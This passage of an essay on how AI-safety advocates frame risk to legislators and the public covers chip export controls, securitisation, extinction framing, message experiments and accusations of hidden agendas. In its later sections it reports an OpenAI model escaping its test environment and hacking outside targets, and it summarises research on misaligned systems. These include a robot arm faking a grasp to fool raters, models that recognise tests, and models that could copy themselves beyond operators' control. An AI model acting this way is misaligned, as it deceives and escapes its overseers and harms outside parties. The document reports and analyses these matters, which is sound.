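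A legislator can't tell these people apart if they all make only the power argument. The same argument may also lead him to oppose the controls. David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser, said that winning the race means "the world runs on the American technology stack", and argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own chips. That reasoning and Huang's lobbying helped loosen the controls. Someone who had also accepted the safety argument would have been harder to persuade, because more American chips in China would shorten the lead that was supposed to give more time for safety work.

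Industry lobbyists have also used the race story against safety rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the belief that removing safety oversight will make a country secure by helping it dominate AI "Regulation Sacrifice". *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) blames talk of existential risk, as well as talk of an arms race, for helping to weaken standards for how much danger is acceptable. Safety advocates probably made the race story more respectable in Washington, but companies were already using it in 2018, so they would surely have used it against SB 1047 anyway.

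Some safety advocates have answered the lobbyists on their own terms. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety testing a new model might cost a company $25 million, at most a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion that training might cost. This is a good reply to the claim that testing would let China win, but it wouldn't help someone who wants to pause AI development for six months.

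The story may also be wrong about China. Transformer points out that the government's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power, which a national AGI project would probably require. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI, and Chinese models are only some months behind American ones. It is therefore much safer to say that Chinese companies are close behind than that the Chinese government is racing the US to superintelligence. Aschenbrenner was careful on this point, writing about what would happen "if and when" the Communist Party took AGI seriously, but he thought Americans should plan as though it would.

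### A forecast that can make itself true

Planning for a race can help start one. In March 2025 the policy writer Anton Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, described how this might happen inside Washington. By securitisation he means moving decisions about AI from civilians and companies to the national security establishment. He was responding to *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Dan Hendrycks of CAIS, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI proposed that great powers threaten sabotage to deter one another from building destabilising AI.

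Leicht noted that military contracts for AI were still tiny, and that President Trump talked almost entirely about civilian benefits when he announced a $500 billion private investment in computing. So Leicht asked why so many people treated securitisation as certain. Leading AI companies could use government ties to keep newcomers out, defence firms wanted contracts, and safety advocates might hope that Republicans who would never regulate a commercial product would agree to make a strategic one safe. Once prominent people predict securitisation, others adapt their proposals or rename their institutes to fit, and money and attention follow until the prediction comes true.

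He thought the result would be hard to reverse. Officials could dismiss outside experts for not having seen the secret evidence, and make decisions out of public view. Military competition could also lead companies to cut more corners on safety. *Against Aschenbrenner* makes a similar argument about the rivalry itself, that Aschenbrenner's account of a dangerous world makes that world more likely.

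Some evidence supports each of these effects. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published a plan, saying in its first line that America was racing for "global dominance" in AI. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has since warned that barriers put up for security reasons could stifle AI worldwide.

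In June 2026 the White House barred foreigners, including Anthropic's own noncitizen employees, from using the company's newest models, according to Jacobin's *The New Cold War Will Be Powered by AI* (2026). The government soon lifted the ban. Anthropic had spent years calling advanced AI a national security matter, so it was hard for the company to object in principle to restricting models on those grounds. But officials reportedly acted because one of the models was good at hacking, and they might have done so whatever Anthropic had said.

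Leicht has since changed his forecast. In *Locked Down* he says that securitisation will happen, because states are powerful and the security risks are real. His new forecast is consistent both with the prophecy having fulfilled itself and with the people he criticised having been right.

Whether an advocate owes her audience this caveat depends on what she is using the forecast for. Suppose there is a 20% chance that China will start a crash programme to build superintelligence if America leaves chips alone, and a 50% chance if America restricts them and declares a race. Suppose also that such a programme would have a 50% chance of catching up without the controls and a 25% chance with them. The chance that China catches up this way is then:

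Without controls: 0.20 × 0.50 = 10%

With controls: 0.50 × 0.25 = 12.5%

Now suppose the adviser tells the legislator only that there is a 50% chance of a Chinese crash programme. He will use that figure both with and without controls, and conclude that controls cut the danger from 25% to 12.5%, when in fact they raise it slightly. Her figure is correct if controls are imposed, but to decide whether to support them he also needs the chance of a crash programme without them. If controls instead cut a programme's chance of success to 15%, the danger would fall to 7.5%, and they would be worth having even though they make a programme more likely.

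An adviser who argues for controls should tell the legislator how she thinks China would react to them. He may already know that rivals respond to each other, but he will assume that she has allowed for it. She doesn't need to warn him about the effect of her own words, because one meeting won't change how Washington talks about AI, but Amodei and Aschenbrenner had audiences large enough to change it. Aschenbrenner did discuss how a close race could push both sides into recklessness, but he presented the race mostly as something America had to win, and said little about how declaring one might bring it on. Wrongly believing that a rival is racing can have serious consequences. The scientists who built the atomic bomb did so partly for fear of a German one, and later learned that Germany had decided against a crash programme in 1942.

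### Whether the controls help at all

Safety advocates disagree about export controls, so a legislator should not assume that the safety argument settles the matter. That argument depends on the controls slowing China down. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chatham House doubts that hardware controls alone can stop China from developing advanced AI. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* raises the broader worry that strict controls encourage other countries to develop competing technology that may surpass America's.

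The argument also works only if the leading country uses its lead to make AI safer. The Trump administration has treated the US lead mainly as a reason to remove rules, and the controls don't require any company to slow down.

After the US government relaxed the H200 rules, one effective altruist argued that the change was probably good for humanity. The writer said that if superintelligence might be near, the world needs an immediate international pause, which depends on trust between Washington and Beijing. The writer also argued that China is unlikely to accept a permanently inferior position, and that the larger the US lead, the more the US would have to give up in an equal deal. The writer suggested that this might be why the superpowers agreed on nuclear arms control only after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

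Others replied that such a pause was unlikely or undesirable, and that without one, controls give America some slack to spend on safety. They also thought that superintelligence built in America would probably be safer. The writer saw some sense in using controls as leverage, but only after China had refused a fair agreement. The administration had imposed the controls first.

Zilan Qian objected to calling export controls "AI safety" because the label leads American researchers to assume that Chinese colleagues will support the controls, which damages cooperation on other risks. Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety* replies that the controls do reduce existential risk, by limiting how many people can build dangerous systems, but also decide who those people will be. A Chinese researcher can want fewer countries to have such power without wanting America to be the one that keeps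 it. Silicon Ranch also says that supporters include people worried about extinction, people hostile to China and protectionists, so outsiders can easily mistake the policy for a purely political one.

Silicon Ranch argues that the current controls interfere with cooperation more than safety requires. It proposes banning all chip sales to China but letting Chinese companies rent computing power, with monitoring for dangerous uses. Anthropic wants Congress to close off that access, and almost every House member who voted in January agreed. A member persuaded by the power argument had no reason to hesitate, but one who had also heard the safety argument might have asked whether renting chips to Chinese companies under supervision would be safer than leaving them to build their own.

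## Calling it security or calling it extinction, 2025–2026

In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, renamed itself the AI Security Institute. The Center for AI Policy explained in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) that English speakers use "safety" for things that may themselves be faulty, such as aircraft, and "security" when they fear an attack. The group said the institute would now cover only harms with a clear perpetrator, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It compared this to worrying only about who the pilot is and ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe.

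The group didn't object to the name itself. It told American officials that they could copy the name as long as their own institute kept studying technical risks as well as misuse. Britain's institute kept studying both under the new name. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. Someone who knew only the new name and the list of perpetrators would not have guessed that the institute was still working on misalignment.

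### A new label on an old agenda

American advocates were considering changing their vocabulary too. In Paris that month, Vice President JD Vance had disavowed "safety" as the theme of the international AI summits, and a growing number of advocates thought they should learn to "speak Republican". Leicht (2025) warned in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* that this would not be enough.

In Leicht's account, politicians in 2023 knew they didn't understand AI, and advocates could bring them leading experts who did, along with warnings about the risks. He credited this approach with two early successes under the British prime minister Rishi Sunak, the Safety Institute and the first international AI safety summit. Advocates could also choose their framing freely, talking to conservatives about national security and to liberals about reining in big tech.

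By 2025 politicians knew more about AI, though less than they thought, so few wanted a neutral explanation. They had also come to see AI safety as a leftover of Biden-era regulation, and an aide could find with one search which side an expert had taken on SB 1047. Leicht imagines Paulus, head of AI security, who goes to Congress to argue for limits on open models and warn about loss of control. People soon notice that he looks a lot like Saulus, the former head of AI safety. When they ask how security differs from safety, he can't easily admit that he uses the word "security" because it appeals to Republicans.

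Leicht concluded that a new name helps only as a sign that the agenda has changed. He thought advocates were spending far more time on how to signal a change than on what to change. They had already added secure data centres and hawkish export controls to their old list of proposals, but the stigma remained. He asked which of their 2023 proposals they would give up, and whether they still planned to worry about arms races and about the national security establishment taking over AI. He published his own warning about such a takeover a month later, so he probably didn't think that worry would be easy to give up.

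Leicht was mainly concerned with what works, but his account of 2023 also raises a question of honesty. An advocate who talked only about national security to a conservative and only about big tech to a liberal may have said nothing false. But if she feared loss of control more than either, she gave both of them the wrong idea of why she had come, and they could find this out by comparing notes. Changing the agenda only partly solves this. She can honestly drop a demand, as people do when they bargain, but if she says she no longer worries about an arms race when she still does, she is lying rather than framing.

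One of Leicht's readers pointed to the American scientists who campaigned for a ban on nuclear tests in the 1950s. Their reasons were moral, but they found they had to support the nuclear deterrent instead of questioning it to influence policy. According to the historical study the reader quoted, their reliance on expertise became a weakness once equally qualified scientists opposed them, and it damaged their image as objective experts. The Senate still approved a partial ban in 1963.

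### The dinner and the litmus test

Leicht wanted advocates to offer politicians something more appealing, but in June 2025 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told advocates to stop guessing what politicians would like. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he describes a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing any of them said was that future AI systems might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries. He feared that AI would begin improving itself and become a superintelligence that wiped everyone out, and he thought this could start in as little as three years.

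The guests behaved like the adviser in the half-hour briefing, and they also gave the official a reason to think that people working on AI did not share his fear. In the comments under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares wrote that such conversations can shut down a legislator's first thoughts about the main problem. He also thought that an advocate who talks to a legislator only about bioweapons this year may exasperate that legislator by returning next year to say that everyone is on course to die.

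The dinner is only one anecdote, and Soares says he is not free to share all the details of such evenings. Some people have told him that the officials he meets are probably just saying what their supporters want to hear. Still, the dinner is a clear example of advocates misjudging their audience, since they raised a milder worry with someone who already had the stronger one.

Soares's test for candour is whether a speaker has "just straightforwardly named the key issue" as she sees it, not how much alarm she causes. A company founder could pass by saying that nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence, that ideally every AI company would close, and that he is building it anyway because he expects to do it better than the next person. Soares calls such conduct perhaps a bit cowardly, but he thinks the statement is courageous if it is true of the founder.

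One statement that fails the test is that "we can all agree" it would be bad if AI enabled terrorists to make bioweapons. Soares counts this as evasive when the speaker thinks the danger from superintelligence is pressing. The same statement would pass if she feared terrorists most, so only she can apply the test with confidence, because the result depends on how she privately ranks the dangers.

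One reader noticed that the sentences Soares approves of say what "I" think, while the ones he rejects speak for the listener, with phrases such as "we can all agree" or "even if you think". This is useful because a speaker who says only what everybody accepts never has to say what she believes.

A footnote makes Soares's standard much easier to meet than the rest of the essay suggests. It allows an advocate to tell a senator her view of the evidence, say that he doesn't have to agree, offer to explain it whenever he likes, and propose working together in the meantime where their interests overlap. The adviser could do this in the first minute and spend the other 29 on pathogens and China. Grice would have called this opting out, and it lets her do most of the security work she might otherwise do under a new label.

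Soares expected the objection that many people in Washington really do care about bioweapons. He asked whether they would still put bioweapons first if the whole world already agreed that the race to superintelligence was suicidal, and he bet that they would not. Advocates could usefully ask themselves the same question. His answer is only a guess about other people, and it may be wrong about some, such as Kevin Esvelt, who was publishing on engineered pandemics before ChatGPT existed.

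### Seven security professionals

Soares's best public evidence came from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he and Eliezer Yudkowsky published in September 2025. The book leads with extinction rather than Iran, as its title suggests. Soares recalls asking only seven national security professionals for advance praise. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one said there wasn't time.

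*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* acknowledges some of the ways this evidence is selective. Few famous people replied to cold emails, and most people who work in AI declined to comment. Most elected officials also declined. Some praised the book privately, but at that point no member of Congress who had done so would praise it publicly. Almost everyone Soares and Yudkowsky reached through a slight personal connection reacted well, and most of them endorsed the book.

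Soares doesn't say how he and Yudkowsky chose the seven security professionals. Even if they had chosen them at random from the whole profession, five out of seven would give a 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 96% for the true rate of strong praise.

The endorsements Soares reprints in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the book's website, also vary in wording. Jon Wolfsthal, a former presidential adviser on national security, wrote that the book makes a "compelling case" that superhuman AI would almost certainly annihilate humanity. Suzanne Spaulding, formerly of the Department of Homeland Security, made the weaker claim that the issue demands attention. John Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, was sceptical that AI would lead to human extinction, but granted that this might be a failure of his imagination and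 supported "prudent steps" against the worst case.

All six were former officials, officers or advisers, so they risked less by speaking than someone in office would. Their statements are still good evidence that security experts will consider an argument about extinction without hearing about terrorists first. One of the friends who had helped draft SB 1047 said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of the Overton window. That remark carries some weight because the friend had thought Soares's advice about the bill was dead wrong.

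The same page on the book's website gives four objections to hiding a fear of extinction behind lost jobs, bioterrorists or the water that data centres use:

1. It is dishonest, and people are good at noticing. Arguments about issues that the speaker thinks secondary tend to come out slightly wrong.
2. It is probably unnecessary, because officials respond better to frank conversation about superintelligence.
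3. Measures against deepfakes or bioterrorism don't stop companies from building superintelligence.
4. There may be no time to lead people up a ladder from familiar worries to unfamiliar ones.

The argument about remedies is the strongest, as the dispute over chip exports illustrates. The claim that people notice is more doubtful. The adviser in the half-hour briefing sincerely thinks bioweapons are dangerous, so her arguments about them may be good, and the legislator has nothing to notice. As for time, Soares cites heads of AI companies who said that AIs better at research than humans could arrive within one to four years, and he says he can't show that they are wrong. If they are roughly right, the slow ladder is a bad plan. But an advocate who expects so little time may also want whatever law can pass this year.

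### The case against bluntness

One commenter on Soares's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* strongly agreed that people should not sound ashamed of their concerns, but was not convinced that they should always share them. The commenter added that someone could courageously say that there is a real threat and that society should do more about it, without claiming that everyone will die.

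Buck, who also disputed Soares's account of SB 1047, objected to treating a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't find it obvious. He argued that listeners wonder whether the speaker thinks they're idiots, is confused about how many people agree, or is an ideologue. They also feel less free to ask why the speaker believes it. Buck tries to signal that "AI is a huge deal" is easier to accept than "the AI might want to take our stuff", and admitted he once annoyed an audience by presenting strange beliefs as obvious.

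Soares agreed that speakers should consider what their listeners already believe, and said he wasn't asking anyone to pretend. He worried about people who argue among themselves over whether the chance of disaster is 25% or 90%. When an official asks them how bad things look, they may convey only uncertainty and never mention that both camps think the situation is reckless. Buck doubted that this happens much. Soares answered that in his own conversations with elected officials, most people had seemed to speak without the courage of their convictions.

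A commenter who spoke from "the 25% perspective" gave a different reason for being guarded. Campaigners for a halt could make many possible futures much worse, the commenter argued, so it would not be honest to say simply that AI development is ridiculous and should stop. The commenter compared this with Iranian leftists who confidently said the same of the Shah's regime and then got an outcome they had not wanted. Another replied that many people with this view end up telling outsiders that stopping is naive, without mentioning that they would like to stop if they could. The first commenter admitted to sometimes leaving this out and now tries to say so more consistently. Holden Karnofsky made nearly the same concession in 2023.

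Even people who favour naming extinction often think it makes a poor first sentence. Leticia García Martínez found that it invites "How so?", and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie thinks it may be the wrong way to begin a first meeting. In spring 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* made a similar argument about talking to the public. It quotes John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that explains AI risk to ordinary people. He says his primary concern is existential risk, but "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". By side roads he means parents' worries about their children and neighbours' anger about data centres.

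Sherman avoids the main problem with the half-hour briefing by saying in public which danger worries him most. A parent who joins one of his campaigns might not know this, but she could find out. Transformer also reports a practical objection from Leicht, who thinks a broad popular movement that campaigns on everyone's concerns will end up dropping existential risk, because causes that draw crowds, such as halting data-centre construction, don't necessarily make good policy. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that organised groups will shape the result.

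Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a very blunt warning that reached the public in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%, and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control.

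Many people took Hubinger's post for a terrible blunder, or for fear-based marketing just before his employer sold shares to the public. Speaking plainly didn't protect him from suspicion, because people could see that his employer might gain from the post. Influential figures in AI had been giving similar odds for years, but millions of people had not known this.

Axios also explains why a probability given without explanation can mislead. People inside an AI lab may use "a 10% chance of doom" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. Other people hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety say before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. An advocate who uses such a figure should add that it is a judgement and isn't based on a record of past disasters.

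### What the message experiments found

A common worry is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines with opening lines about existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in one newspaper's style so that the texts would differ mainly in content.

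Reading about existential risks raised people's belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but there was no such drop in the larger third experiment. Whatever they read, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. Mentioning extinction therefore probably won't draw concern away from other problems, but a few headlines won't make it most people's main worry either.

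Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked which messages would get people to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each asking which of four randomly chosen messages was most compelling and which was least. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly, and those about existential risk came last.

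The result gives some support to people who recommend describing AI risk in language that appeals to Republicans, because the weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest people. Existential risk ranked last or second to last with most groups, and no higher than fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

But the method measures only how messages rank against each other. Even if all 18 would have persuaded someone to sign a petition, one would still have come last. With three messages per theme, one bad sentence can also drag down a theme's average. The mental health average fell sharply because of a line about an AI therapist that "made me doubt what's even real anymore"; without that line, people chose the theme as best about as often as worst. And nobody explained anything to the participants, whereas an adviser has half an hour.

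Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction framing did poorly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledge an apparent counterexample in *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that did affect public opinion. They respond that viewers knew about Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War.

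They say catastrophic risks first moved them to act, but they recommend mobilising people around jobs and children to create political demand for measures that would also reduce those risks. They published this plan, so they can't fairly be accused of hiding it. A parent who signs a petition for safer chatbots gets what she was promised if the law she helps to pass makes chatbots safer. If organisers then present her signature as support for measures against superintelligence, she can reasonably complain.

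Extinction also came last in a British trial in March 2026. Social Change Lab, a research group, had 3,467 adults read about different AI harms and measured how willing they were to act. Extinction scored 14 on an index where environmental harms scored 100. However, reading about AI in warfare raised people's concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did, possibly because an account of warfare shows how a disaster could happen. If so, the national security framing could make people more concerned about the larger danger of extinction, as long as the speaker goes on to mention it.

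People who hear a longer explanation may react differently. On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about his book, discussed it for about 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared anonymous surveys from before and after the event, matching responses from 89 of the roughly 180 attendees. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%.

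That jump looks larger than it was, because people chose between broad ranges and the median moved up by one range. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it. The 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject moved most, with nine raising their estimate and none lowering it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

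The audience chose to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and their starting estimates were far above the 5% median AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this, and add that people may have felt social pressure to report higher estimates after hearing the speaker. The study also had no control group. The results show that an hour of direct argument didn't drive these listeners away from the idea, but not whether an hour-long talk on bioweapons would have done more or less.

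The most useful evidence on party differences comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports two rounds of groups held in July and August with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

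Between the rounds, the full story emerged of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face. The second script replaced the warnings with this story, which had a sizeable effect. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Claims that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible, and people began comparing the situation with *The Terminator* and *2001*. The new script also admitted that the subject sounds like Hollywood, which may have helped.

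Engagious therefore recommends beginning with jobs, privacy and harm to children, moving on to the Hugging Face incident, and only then describing future catastrophes, including AI that threatens people by itself. The script still includes loss of control, so it is compatible with Soares's litmus test, but it conflicts with his advice to answer doubters by citing Nobel laureates and the heads of laboratories. Conservatives, at least, may not find the heads of laboratories persuasive.

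The groups were small and not random samples, and several parts of the script changed between rounds, so the evidence is suggestive at best. In the first round, people supported all six proposed policies, including government testing, incident reports, a "kill switch" and stronger chip export controls, whether or not they feared catastrophe. Conservatives worried more about China, and some conservative men feared that nothing would bind China if America regulated itself, but most of those men supported a binding international agreement. An advocate who wants these policies would therefore gain little by hiding a fear of extinction. The six policies did not include a halt, so it is unknown whether the same is true for an advocate who wants one.

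Advocates who present themselves as AI scientists may also start with less credibility than the climatologist in the Facebook experiment. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, based on a national panel of American adults from 2023 to 2025, found that people rated AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general, largely because they thought AI science was having unintended consequences. These attitudes were less politicised than attitudes to climate science, which gives advocates a little more room to make the same case to both parties than Leicht's account suggests.

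None of these studies tested whether people trust a speaker less after learning that she kept quiet about what she feared most. An adviser deciding how to open a briefing can learn from them which messages appeal to the public, but not how much trust she would lose if a legislator found out what she had left out.

### Misalignment as a security problem

One of Leicht's readers suggested a way around the choice between the security and extinction framings. If AI may slip out of human control, the reader wrote, governments should treat it as a security threat and "a potential adversary in its own right". In March 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defence think tank, published a working paper along these lines. *Off Target*, by Caleb Withers and two colleagues, is about misalignment in military and intelligence systems.

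The paper separates misalignment, in which an AI system learns the wrong aim during training, from corruption by an adversary. In one experiment, researchers trained a robot arm to grasp objects by having people rate what they saw through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping. In another, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right.

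Withers and colleagues distinguish misalignment from ordinary unreliability. Making an unreliable system more capable usually helps, but making a targeting system more capable when it has learned to pick the wrong targets only makes it better at hitting them. A misaligned system may also look fine in tests because its wrong aim happens to produce the right behaviour under test conditions. This is especially worrying in war, where conditions rarely match those in training and the enemy tries to create surprises. They add that some models now recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of this more than 80% of the time in some tests of misalignment, compared with under 10% for the previous model.

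The paper singles out two dangers that may be irreversible. A model with strong hacking skills might copy itself to outside computers, where its operators could no longer easily change it or shut it down. A model that helps build its successors might pass its faults on to them. Both are early steps in the scenario Soares fears, described in terms a defence official would use. CNAS recommends hiring alignment experts, funding research that companies neglect, buying from at least two developers, and running exercises that assume a model is working against its operators.

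By Leicht's standard this is a real change of agenda. If someone asked Paulus how his proposals differed from last year's, he could fairly answer that he is asking the government to be a more careful customer, not to restrict what companies may publish. Coefficient Giving funded the paper, as CNAS discloses, and one of the three writers had worked for the Center for AI Safety. Neither fact shows how any of them privately ranks the risks, and since the whole paper is about misalignment, it would be hard to accuse them of hiding their concern about it.

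The paper doesn't discuss extinction, though. This leaves out nothing if its writers don't expect extinction. But if any of them thought superintelligence would probably kill everyone, the paper would fail Soares's test, because a reader would learn that misalignment can ruin a mission but not that a writer thought it could end the human race.

Security officials may also draw their own conclusions. They can agree that misalignment is a threat and take it to mean, above all, a model that won't do what the Pentagon wants. The Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026 had already accepted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In its dispute with Anthropic that winter, the department objected to limits the company wanted on the use of its models, and the department's chief technology officer said that Claude would "pollute" the military's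 supply chain.

A speaker can name misalignment and talk about national security in the same briefing, but the remedies still differ. CNAS treats alignment as something America needs in order to use AI more widely, and expects the advantage to go to whoever can deploy reliable systems. Soares wants nobody to build superintelligence. An official who accepted everything in *Off Target* would have good reason to fund alignment research but no reason to support a halt. An adviser who wants a halt could honestly hand him the paper, provided she told him she doubts anyone will solve alignment in time.

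## Accusations of a hidden agenda, 2023–2026

The people who argued about wording in 2023 and 2025 mostly shared a fear of advanced AI. Outsiders made a harsher accusation, that advocates' stated reasons were a cover for a billionaire's ideology or a company's profits. Jacobin's attack on the chip controls was an early example. Such accusations usually combine claims about money or connections with claims about motives. Reporters can check the claims about money or connections but mostly can't check those about motives.

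### Salaries in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In Fortune's (2023) summary, a funder with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". Critics feared that the network's focus on long-term risks would distract Congress.

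The story raised two suspicions that are hard to reconcile. A funder with friends in AI companies might want lawmakers to go easy on those companies, while a funder afraid of AI would want lawmakers to be afraid too. Both could be true if frightened lawmakers wrote rules that only the biggest companies could afford to follow, an argument critics of Anthropic have often made. The tie to Anthropic was real, since Karnofsky was married to its president.

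Days later, Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that several well-funded groups, most of them linked to effective altruism, had formed in Washington within months. Some were openly pushing for limits on the development of advanced models.

The claim about influence is the best documented. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Jason Matheny told an internal RAND meeting that October that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and a White House action expected the following week. He had once sat on the advisory board of the Horizon Institute, the non-profit that placed the fellows. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told reporters that Horizon's fellows should not work on policies in which their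 funder has an interest.

Stretton's objection holds even if every fellow is sincere. Knowing who pays a fellow doesn't reveal what she told a member of Congress or which danger she privately ranked first. But a legislator treats the people in his own office as working for him, so he has more reason to expect them to disclose an outside salary than to expect an adviser in a half-hour briefing to volunteer her fears. If he knows who pays the fellow, he can take that into account, but his voters can do so only if someone tells them too.

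### A neutral report and a campaign

In March 2024 the consulting firm Gladstone AI released a report on the national security risks of advanced AI, for which the State Department had paid $250,000. On the same day Mark Beall, one of its three authors, launched Americans for AI Safety, which he said was the first AI safety super PAC he knew of. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Beall had still been Gladstone's chief executive in January.

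A reporter at VentureBeat found the timing strange and asked both sides about it. Jeremie Harris, another co-founder of Gladstone, said the State Department had commissioned the work in October 2022 and wanted "a neutral source of expert technical analysis". He said the firm had taken no outside funding and had no ties to any organisation with an interest in the outcome. He also said Beall's group was entirely independent and Gladstone had played no part in choosing its launch date. Beall seemed to connect the paper and his group more closely. He said Gladstone had done "a great service" with its paper, but "now, the real work begins", meaning getting Congress to pass a first law.

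Harris and Beall may both have been telling the truth. The State Department's commission predated the super PAC by more than a year, and Beall had written publicly on X in January that the country needed safeguards "before we get an AI 9/11". But in Pielke's terms, the State Department had hired a science arbiter, and one of the arbiters went straight on to raise money for a campaign on the same subject. Anyone who read about both on the same morning could reasonably wonder whether he had been campaigning all along, and he could have waited a month with little harm to himself.

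Other critics criticized the report's authors and methods. One sceptic said a Twitter poll would have been more representative than Gladstone's conversations with more than 200 officials, experts and staff of leading AI companies. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt found an old LessWrong comment in which Edouard Harris, another author, called the paperclip maximizer "a very deep and interesting question". The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about an AI that is told to make paperclips and destroys everything else in the process.

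Weiss-Blatt's find resembles the charge against the adviser in the half-hour briefing, because it suggests that someone writing about national security was really worried about runaway machines. It is weak evidence, since people can find a thought experiment interesting without expecting it to come true. Gladstone's report also discussed extinction openly. William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, mocked TIME's account of the report for predicting an "extinction level event".

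### "Propaganda money"

In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed Americans' distrust of the technology on what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces Sacks's argument to Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups that want strict regulation or a moratorium. By her count, a few donors linked to effective altruism had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. Open Philanthropy was by far the largest donor, and the others included Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

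Sacks said this "propaganda money" had reshaped the American debate. As proof he cited polling in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

The billion dollars includes money for research as well as publicity, and Open Philanthropy has paid for alignment work at OpenAI and Anthropic. The polling doesn't support Sacks much either, because China and America differ in many ways besides how much effective altruists spend there, including how freely people can criticise a technology that the government promotes. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out that Americans worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, whereas the donors worry about extinction. Extinction came last in the message experiments of 2025 and 2026, so if the donors were trying to make the public fear superintelligence,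 they had little success.

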